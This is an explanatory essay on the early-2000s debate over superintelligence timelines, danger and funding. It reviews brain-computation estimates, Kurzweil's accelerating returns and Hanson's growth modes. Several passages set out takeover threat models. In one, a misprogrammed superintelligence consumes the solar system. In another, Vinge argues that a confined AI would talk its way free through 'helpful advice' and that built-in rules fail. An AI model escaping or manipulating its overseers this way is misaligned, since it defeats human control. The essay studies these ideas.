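# Was superintelligent AI an imminent existential threat? The early-2000s debate over timing and funding

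## What was claimed around 2000, and by whom

Around 2000, a small number of scientists, philosophers and programmers argued that machines far more intelligent than people might exist within a few decades, that they could end humanity, and that donors should fund work on the problem immediately. They published mostly in futurist journals, on mailing lists and on their own web pages. Critics replied that such machines were very far off or impossible, that engineered viruses or tiny self-copying machines would become deadly sooner, or that money spent so early would be wasted.

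The case has three parts, and people accepted or rejected them separately. The timing claim is that superintelligence will arrive within some stated number of years. The danger claim is that its arrival could destroy humanity. The funding claim is that people should spend money on the problem now. Each claim needs its own evidence. A graph of computer speeds is evidence about timing but not about danger. An argument about such a machine's goals applies equally if nobody builds one until 2300. And somebody could accept both the timing and danger claims but still oppose funding if they thought nobody in 2000 knew enough to do useful work.

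Seven people turn up throughout the debate:

- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote academic papers on when superintelligence might come and on how humanity might go extinct.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, when he was 20. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, extrapolated long-run curves of technological progress and liked where they led.
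- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the brain and the date when machines would match it.
- Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together.
- Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, thought the enthusiasts were ignoring how badly software lagged behind hardware.
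- Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that smarter machines would set off a runaway, since designers tend to make the easy improvements first.

### Superintelligence, human-level AI and existential threat

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined "superintelligence" as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects that one can hold a conversation with. A program that could beat everyone alive at chess but do nothing else would fall far short of this definition.

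Human-level AI is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can, which researchers now usually call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Writers around 2000 often did not distinguish the two, because they expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect this. AIs could help build better AIs. Faster chips would speed up a machine's thinking even if nobody improved the program. Engineers could also copy a skill that one machine had learned into another without repeating the training.

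Two years later, Bostrom (2000) quantified the second of these effects in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He wrote that if computer speeds kept doubling every two years, machines would think over a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching human level. He conceded that AI research might hit diminishing returns and that he saw no clear way to tell in advance. A forecast of human-level AI therefore implies superintelligence only if progress is assumed to continue past that level, and this assumption was disputed from the start.

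An existential threat is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. The idea comes from Bostrom (2002), who distinguished such threats in *Existential Risks* from disasters that humanity could eventually recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. He counted a badly programmed superintelligence as an existential threat. In his example, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This happens because the machine's makers specified its goal carelessly and it has enough intellectual advantage to carry it out, not because it is hostile to anyone.

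Bostrom also counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster, because it would prevent humanity from reaching most of its potential. Anyone who accepted his definition therefore could not treat a permanent halt to technology as the safe option.

"Imminent" is harder to define, because it depends on how long the preparations take. A superintelligence thirty years away is already imminent if making it safe takes thirty years of research, but if the research takes only two, there is plenty of time to wait and see.

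### From Good's explosion to Vinge's singularity

The idea was about 35 years old by then. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

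Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers frequently quote the sentence without this condition. That leaves out most of the claim about danger. Good had no method of control to offer and hoped the machine would supply one.

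He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed by a wide margin. In the century's last year, Bostrom admitted that nothing yet even resembled an intelligent machine, if intelligence meant the general-purpose kind that people have.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, took up Good's argument in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. To avoid making a prediction that could be postponed indefinitely, Vinge gave specific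 dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's forecast covered four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build an intelligent computer, a large computer network might "wake up", people might become superhumanly intelligent through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. Any one of these would have fulfilled the forecast, and Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI. He based the date mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

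He also described what failure would look like. If single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. This would happen because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and it would leave people with very powerful machines that never woke up.

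Vinge called the event a "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word when recalling a conversation with fellow mathematician John von Neumann about technological change so fast that human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the singularity was essentially the arrival of superhuman minds, after which "our models must be discarded". In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he meant a place where the rules change profoundly and the future becomes less knowable, and that nothing had to become infinite.

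Other writers used "singularity" differently. Yudkowsky meant only the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, while Kurzweil meant a later and larger transformation in which people merge with their machines. Bostrom complained in 1998 that Vinge's version conflated very fast progress, the arrival of superintelligence and an unforeseeable future. He had a practical reason to object to the last of these, because if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could know which actions beforehand would make it better or worse, and the funding claim would fail.

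Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and suspected it was not the scariest. He did not expect confinement to work. He compared it to being locked in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thought building strict rules into the machine was no better, because a machine with rules tight enough to be safe would be less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model. He thought competition would defeat legal bans as well.

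That left him hoping that people could influence the starting conditions. He recommended more work on networks and on how people and computers work together, but he did not ask anyone to fund safety research. He added that he was not proposing less money for AI.

In 2005 Vinge said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely future barring a catastrophe. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) repeated his earlier range of 2005 to 2030, which had four years left as of December 2026.

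### What AI could do in 2000

The best-known achievement of the time came in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue was built to play chess and could do little else.

Other areas had made modest progress. Bostrom quoted Moravec's remark that by 1997 computers were suddenly reading text and recognising speech, and robots were driving themselves across country. The most ambitious attempt to give a computer general knowledge was CYC, a huge database of facts and rules of thumb with a program for drawing conclusions from them. A team had been entering its contents by hand for more than a decade, and Bostrom did not expect CYC to persuade any sceptics.

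Bostrom also considered artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learn from examples. Engineers usually trained them with backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to adjust the strength of the connections. According to Bostrom, it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand units but scaled badly beyond that, so he looked to neuroscience for better learning rules. This was a mistake, as researchers train the enormous networks behind today's AI with backpropagation. In 1965, Good had guessed better when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

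Hardware was also limited. Bostrom estimated that a high-end personal computer could perform about a billion instructions per second, and that the fastest supercomputer was ten thousand times faster. By the usual estimates, the brain was still between ten and ten thousand times more powerful than that supercomputer.

Nobody in 2000 could make the case by pointing to an existing program. The evidence had to come from hardware trends, the existence of working human brains, and reasoning about what a very intelligent machine would do. Sceptics could fairly say that there was no working system yet, but that did not settle how long it would take to build one.

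### People who held one claim without the others

In early 2000, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described how to build a seed AI, a program that starts below human level and redesigns itself to become smarter. The target was to finish it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, though Yudkowsky said this was not the most likely date. He chose the target because he thought other, more destructive technologies might arrive around then, and he wanted the AI to come first. Once the AI had improved itself far enough, it would decide what to do next.

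The Singularity Institute's stated mission in 2000 was likewise to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are safe for people. The same timeline dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. The early funding claim was thus a request for money to build this AI, which was supposed to be safe.

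Good, by contrast, grew more pessimistic. In 1998, when he was in his eighties, he wrote a short biographical note for a computing award, and Barrat found a copy among his papers. Good recalled his old opening line about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. The passage Barrat quotes gives no new date, although Good's own deadline was only two years away. This doesn't show that he thought the danger remote, but his reason for fear, rivalry between countries, did not depend on the forecast being right.

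Bostrom was unsure when superintelligence would arrive, but he still wanted research on it. He later explained that his 1998 paper had set out the case for superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century, and that one could also make a case against it. In March 2008 he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033. In 2002 he had put the chance of an existential disaster from any cause at no less than 25%, and argued that even about 1% would justify very serious attention because so much was at stake. He observed that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks, and called for more research.

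He suggested more money for specific programmes such as tracking asteroids and preparing for epidemics, but he did not ask for an AI safety budget. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help people deal with the other dangers, above all nanotechnology.

The Singularity Institute also eventually stopped predicting dates. In a later statement of its purpose, its staff wrote that they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur and wanted to work out how to make its consequences good. The institute was therefore asking donors to fund work with no deadline. Its staff also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, not just faster chips.

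## Estimates from computing power and long-run trends

Hardware was the part of the timing claim that people could calculate. Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil each estimated how many operations per second (ops) a human brain performs, compared that with the fastest computer, and worked out how long computers would take to catch up if their speed kept doubling. Their dates ran from 2004 to the late 2020s.

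### Bostrom's calculation

The human brain contains about 10^11 neurons, or a hundred billion. Each has about 5,000 synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons, and each synapse carries about 100 signals per second. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom assumed that one signal holds 5 bits of information. Multiplying these gives:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 ops

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 and thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so the brain seems to repeat much of its work many times. The calculation also counts each bit that crosses a synapse as one computer operation, by convention rather than measurement. For a lower estimate, he used Moravec's figure of 10^14 ops.

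The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Moore's law is the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate. Bostrom gave the doubling time as 18 months but noted that the latest data suggested 12, so he calculated with both. The number of doublings needed to get from the 1997 speed to the target speed, multiplied by 12 or 18 months, gives the time from December 1997 to the estimated date.

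| Target | Growth needed | Doublings | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 67-fold | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10^17 ops | 67,000-fold | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 167,000-fold | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom published a range of 2004 to 2008 based on Moravec's figure, which is one year wider than the calculation gives, and a range of 2015 to 2024 based on his own upper estimate. The second range follows only if that estimate is 2.5 × 10^17, so he evidently extrapolated before rounding.

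This method is attractive because the brain estimate can be badly wrong without changing the predicted date much. Bostrom considered an objection about the exact timing of neurons' firing that might have raised his upper estimate tenfold, and pointed out that this would delay the date by only three to five years. But the delay is that short only if computing speeds keep doubling quickly. If doubling takes five years, a tenfold error shifts the date by more than sixteen years.

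He trusted Moore's law only until about 2012, or for about fifteen years. He expected engineers to reach the limits of the existing silicon technology in about 2007, but computing had already survived several changes of technology, and he listed several candidates for the next. He also noticed that people used the law to describe different things, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the chip's speed, or the amount of computing a given sum buys. By August 2000 he had settled on the last of these, because he thought superintelligence depended on how much computing someone could buy for, say, $100 million.

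### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin layer of cells at the back of the eye. Retinal cells compare neighbouring points and successive moments, and they send the brain about a million reports of edges and movements roughly ten times per second. Moravec had built robot vision programs that did the same thing, and he estimated that each detection took about 100 computer instructions. A million detections at 100 instructions each, ten times per second, makes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he scaled the figure up to 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

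Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by volume. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given him 10^12 ops. The fastest computer of 1997 was already faster than that. Bostrom described the method as if Moravec had multiplied by the number of neurons, but the figure Bostrom used comes from scaling by volume.

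Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 ops, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction. An estimate ten times higher would have passed the same check if Kasparov could apply one three-hundredth.

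The low estimate, 10^14, also depends on knowing how to write very efficient programs. It allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate one. The program would have to imitate each group of about a thousand neurons as a whole, without simulating the individual neurons. Bostrom conceded that nobody in 1998 knew how to do this for the cortex, and that people might learn how only after building a human-level AI some other way.

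Both men also had to guess who would get to use the machines. Moravec expected the biggest supercomputers to be fast enough within a decade, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to make one artificial person when there were millions of real ones. He therefore based his estimate on when a fast enough machine would cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first supercomputer that was fast enough and the first that AI researchers could experiment on.

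Moravec had the answer to his own question elsewhere in the essay. He expected big computers at the factory to learn from large sets of training data, and the makers to copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper robots. If one training run can serve millions of customers, spending far more than twenty million dollars on it makes sense, and AI companies now do so.

In comments published with the essay, Hanson questioned whether computing power was what held AI back. Moravec had argued that AI stagnated from 1960 to 1990 because the machines its researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions per second. Hanson replied that if progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, one could speed up the field by firing most researchers and giving their computers to the rest. He also pointed out that progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision and speech recognition,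 which many researchers had avoided because those problems seemed to need fast machines. They preferred problems where the program seemed to lack knowledge, and faster chips might not help with those.

Moravec answered that the field's founders had made a "giant mistake" in copying conscious reasoning, since most human skill is unconscious and takes enormous amounts of both computing and accumulated knowledge. His answer has held up well, because today's language models acquire their knowledge by using vast amounts of computing to process vast amounts of text, which means the shortage of knowledge was partly a shortage of computing.

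Bostrom based his separate argument about software on neuroscience. The cortex seems to start out much the same throughout. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. If the same tissue can learn such different jobs, it may follow only a few learning rules. Bostrom guessed, wildly by his own account, that researchers would know enough about these rules and the brain's initial wiring by 2012. He was right that a few general learning methods can handle very different tasks, though those methods did not come from neuroscience.

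### What happened when the dates arrived

In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops, more than twice Moravec's estimate for the brain. He also reported that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. There had still been none by March 2008, when he wrote the postscript in which he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

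This could mean that the brain does much more than 10^14 ops, or that the hardware was fast enough but nobody knew how to program it. The method can't distinguish between these explanations. Bostrom supplied some evidence for the first. Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, had just set out to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail, and Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take 2 × 10^19 ops, about a hundred times his own upper estimate. Lanier's complaint that software was not keeping up with chips fits the second explanation.

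Supercomputers reached that upper estimate within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024. On the standard speed test for ranking them, the American machine Summit reached 1.2 × 10^17 ops in June 2018. Japan's Fugaku reached 4.2 × 10^17 in June 2020, which also passed the unrounded figure. The forecast was impressively accurate, given that it was made in the 1990s and computing speed had to grow roughly a hundred-thousandfold.

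Bostrom was slightly lucky with a later version, from 2000, which gave a single date for the upper estimate, before 2019. The date follows if Blue Gene reached 10^15 ops in about 2005 and speeds then doubled every two years. By October 2005 Blue Gene had reached only about a quarter of that speed, but the record speed then doubled about every 17 months until Summit, so the two errors cancelled.

The doubling time did get longer. It was about 13 months between December 1997 and October 2005, 17 months from then until June 2018, and about 20 months from then until November 2024, when the American machine El Capitan reached 1.7 × 10^18 ops.

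So the hardware forecast was good, but it supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Once computers are as fast as a brain, sceptics can no longer argue, as they reasonably could in 1997, that AI must be remote because machines are thousands of times too slow. AI might still arrive decades after computers reach that speed, if the software takes longer, or before then, if a clever program needs fewer operations than the brain does.

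### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Bostrom used fixed doubling times. Kurzweil thought the doubling time would keep shrinking, and that this would continue through whatever technology replaced silicon chips.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 twentieth-century machines. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Growth had continued as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology eventually reaches its limits, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He thought another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, would then take over.

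He attributed the acceleration to feedback. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, models this with equations. Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives faster computers, so V = aW. Faster computers help people learn, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, dW/dt = bV. Combining these gives dW/dt = abW, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

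Kurzweil then added money. Spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, as N = c·e^(kt), and knowledge now grows in proportion to speed and spending together:

dW/dt = bNV = abc·e^(kt)·W

The growth rate of W is abc·e^(kt), which is itself growing exponentially. The solution has the form W = W₀·exp((abc/k)·e^(kt)), an exponential inside an exponential, which Kurzweil called "double exponential" growth. (In the 2001 essay he had solved this equation wrongly and got an exponent that grows only as the square of time.)

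To fit the historical data he used a specific formula. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The doubling times that follow from it show what he was committed to.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
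| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |

The fit to twentieth-century data is evidence that growth sped up during that century. Predictions for later years depend on the equations, and small changes to them give completely different futures. If each improvement to computers is harder to find than the last, b falls over time and the doubling times can lengthen. If knowledge instead grows at a rate proportional to its own square, it becomes infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil considered this last possibility and rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. His singularity is therefore a period when change is too fast for unaided people to follow, rather than a point where anything becomes infinite.

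In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, using 1,000 connections per neuron where Bostrom had used 5,000. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10^16. He expected supercomputers to reach that level around 2010 and $1,000 to buy as much computing power by about 2023. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. He later gave the year as 2029 and bet on it. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

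Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when a curve crosses a billion. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a later review of his forecast, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, objects that it is not obvious why a billion should be the right number. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by the early 2030s, and AI Impacts found no explanation of why that would be less disruptive than what he expected in the mid-2040s.

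Kurzweil was nearly right about supercomputers. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations per second in November 2011, about a year later than he had forecast. He was much less accurate about price, which is the subject of his law. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of the 10^16 operations per second he had forecast, even on data that Kurzweil himself collected. His forecast had already assumed a hundredfold saving from hardware designed for neural networks.

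The money spent on AI grew much faster than prices fell. *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that the record computing capacity of a single data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026. Neither Bostrom nor Kurzweil projected such fast growth for those years, and companies achieved it mainly by buying more chips. Spending can't grow faster than the rest of the economy indefinitely, so this growth has a limit that growth from falling prices would not have.

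Kurzweil mostly expected engineers to develop the software by copying the brain, eventually by sending billions of tiny robots through its blood vessels to scan it from inside. He thought this would be practical by 2030, and nobody is close. But he also wrote in 2001 that computers could read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This prediction was a few years early, but it fairly describes how companies train language models.

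### Hand-picked milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil extended his law from computers to the whole of history. He estimated that the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The first decade would bring 20 years of progress, the next 40, then 80, up to 10,240 for the last, for a total of 20,460.

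Kurzweil's evidence was a series of charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. Each chart plots how long ago an event happened against the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. Kurzweil had chosen the events in the first chart himself, but he argued that the choice made no difference because fifteen lists from different sources showed the same pattern.

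Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, had compiled those lists. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that there were fourteen and that two were not independent of the others. A Nobel laureate had supplied one without dates, which Modis added himself. The other consisted of Modis's own guesses, made while looking at the other lists. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", came with dates and ran from the Big Bang to the present. Kurzweil reached a total of fifteen by counting Modis's average of thirteen of the lists as another source.

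The charts would be flawed even with perfect data. People know far more about the last few centuries than about the Jurassic, so any list of important events is weighted towards the present. The wait after an event also can't be longer than the time since it happened, which pushes the points towards a sloping line whichever events one chooses. If the waits shrink in proportion to the time before the present, they reach zero at the present, so the same chart drawn in 1900 would have put the singularity in 1900.

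Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

Modis's main objection was that nothing grows exponentially forever. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until the grass runs short, and their numbers follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens at a ceiling. The standard equation is X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t−t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that the two don't differ by 15% until growth reaches about 13% of its ceiling. Someone with only early data therefore can't tell which curve the growth is following.

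Kurzweil said that technology around 2005 was at the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. Modis looked at past cases where people had thought they saw an explosion, such as American oil production and world population. In 2006 he concluded that after such a point the quantity grows by a further factor of less than 100. Applied to Kurzweil's projection for 2045, that factor puts the limit for supercomputers just under 10^25 ops, while Kurzweil eventually expected 10^50 or more.

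That may be enough to rule out Kurzweil's singularity, but not human-level AI, because a limit of 10^25 is a hundred million times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain.

Forecasts from S-curves have also been poor. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most another eightfold. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson chip, had about 3 billion, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI training chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. He also repeated a forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% of the population after ten years, before rising again later. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world was online. A curve will almost certainly flatten somewhere, but the claim about timing depends on where, which is much harder to predict.

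In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis tested the milestones again with twenty more years of data. An exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he found none. His own S-curve put the next at around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances including AI. But his test has the same weakness as the charts, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. Someone who considered the arrival of modern neural networks in the 2010s as important as the transistor would say that Modis had missed one.

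### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) used economic output rather than milestones, fitting curves to estimates of the world's total output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but most people lived close to subsistence, so the economist Brad De Long could infer it from population estimates.

Smooth acceleration fitted the data badly. The best-fitting curve that reaches infinity on a definite date put that date in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. Demographers already had a famous warning against such curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and the title of their paper gave the date when it became infinite as Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

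Hanson got a much better fit, with an average error of 1.7%, from three periods of ordinary exponential growth.

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry looks strange because the model allows for gradual transitions. Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode, and if a is close to zero, the two blend for a very long time. From the data, he estimated a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land, and 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it. On this account, the world was still in the middle of the industrial revolution in 2000.

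Each new mode doubled output about 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If another mode brings a similar speed-up, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when that mode would begin, Hanson assumed that industry would last for about as much growth as an earlier mode had. Two of the resulting dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed, and a third was 2072. A slightly different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that anyone who took the model seriously would find it hard to avoid expecting a very dramatic change within the next century. Hanson had revised the paper by December 2000, and in its summary he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

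The timing was always the weakest part. In June 1998, Hanson told a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) that the change might come within about 50 years. That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he used a different model, based on the supply and demand for investment, and got about a century and a half. He also tested the growth modes by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, but the date of industry's takeover moved forty years later, to 2060.

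When two modes contribute equally, as the formula has farming and industry doing in 2020, the economy's growth rate is the average of theirs. Output should then have been doubling about every twelve and a half years, and accelerating. But *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay that also uses De Long's data, estimates that world output took 15 years to double in the period ending in 1975, 20 years in the period ending in 1995, and longer since. The industrial speed-up that Hanson thought was half finished seems to have stopped.

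The forecast also rests on very little data. Hanson had only two transitions between economic modes to generalise from, and got a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode.

Still, Hanson's argument is useful as a separate check because it doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power. It gives some reason not to dismiss an enormous economic change merely because nobody alive has seen one, since a farmer in 1700 could have dismissed industry for the same reason. But the argument doesn't support the claim that AI in particular would cause the change. For that, Hanson cited Moravec and Kurzweil, who expected a desktop computer to match the brain in the mid-2020s.

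### A lifetime of thinking and a training run

Bostrom compares speeds, but companies now describe their AI models by training compute, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define as the total number of operations used to train a model. Converting a brain's speed into a total requires choosing a length of time. A brain running at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second would perform between 10^23 and 10^26 operations in 10^9 seconds, or by the age of about 32.

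AI models entered this range in 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations. Regulators later set thresholds near the top of the range. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an American framework for controlling AI exports used a threshold of 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025).

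OpenAI's GPT-4 also fell inside the range. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each GPT model up to then had used roughly a hundred times more computing than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the trend. That puts GPT-4 at about 10^25 operations, which a brain would perform in about three years at Bostrom's upper estimate, or in about 3,000 years at Moravec's.

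This is a good result for the people who made these estimates in the 1990s, but the comparison is very rough. Bostrom counted bits crossing synapses, Moravec counted instructions in vision programs, and AI companies count multiplications and additions, with no agreed way to convert between them. A brain also uses much of its capacity for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. It starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, whereas a language model starts with random settings and is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The two brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and on Moravec's scale a factor of a million separates a housefly from a human, so a match within a factor of ten means little.

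The comparison of speeds also left out how long training takes. A computer running at 10^17 ops, the speed that Summit reached in 2018, would need 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. To perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, a computer has to run at about 10^19 ops, a hundred times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain. His date was for a computer that could run a brain, and training one in a few months would require a much faster computer.

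A training total also soon stops being meaningful, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of computing. Transformer reported that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text, than for its predecessor's, partly because researchers had found ways to improve performance with less computing. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms. None of the curves from around 2000 measured algorithmic progress. That progress still depends on computing, though, because researchers need it to run their experiments.

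## The argument that AI would improve itself suddenly

The forecasts based on computing power assume that people keep doing the engineering. Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines take over that work, and Yudkowsky thought they could do so long before they matched people at everything else. A seed AI only has to program well enough to improve its own design, and each version can then find improvements the last one missed.

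If this is right, superintelligence could be near without appearing to be. Anyone can follow the speed of the fastest supercomputer from year to year, but a seed AI might spend years as an unimpressive program and then go from well below human level to well above it in weeks, once each gain started to speed up the next. People outside the project would see little beforehand that would prompt them to prepare.

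This makes the argument hard to use for predicting a date. If AI would look weak until shortly before the explosion, then people in 2000 should have expected to see weak AI whether the explosion was coming in 2005 or in 2105. The argument is a good reason not to be reassured by weak programs, but predicting a year requires some account of how and when somebody would build the seed AI.

### Yudkowsky's route to a seed AI

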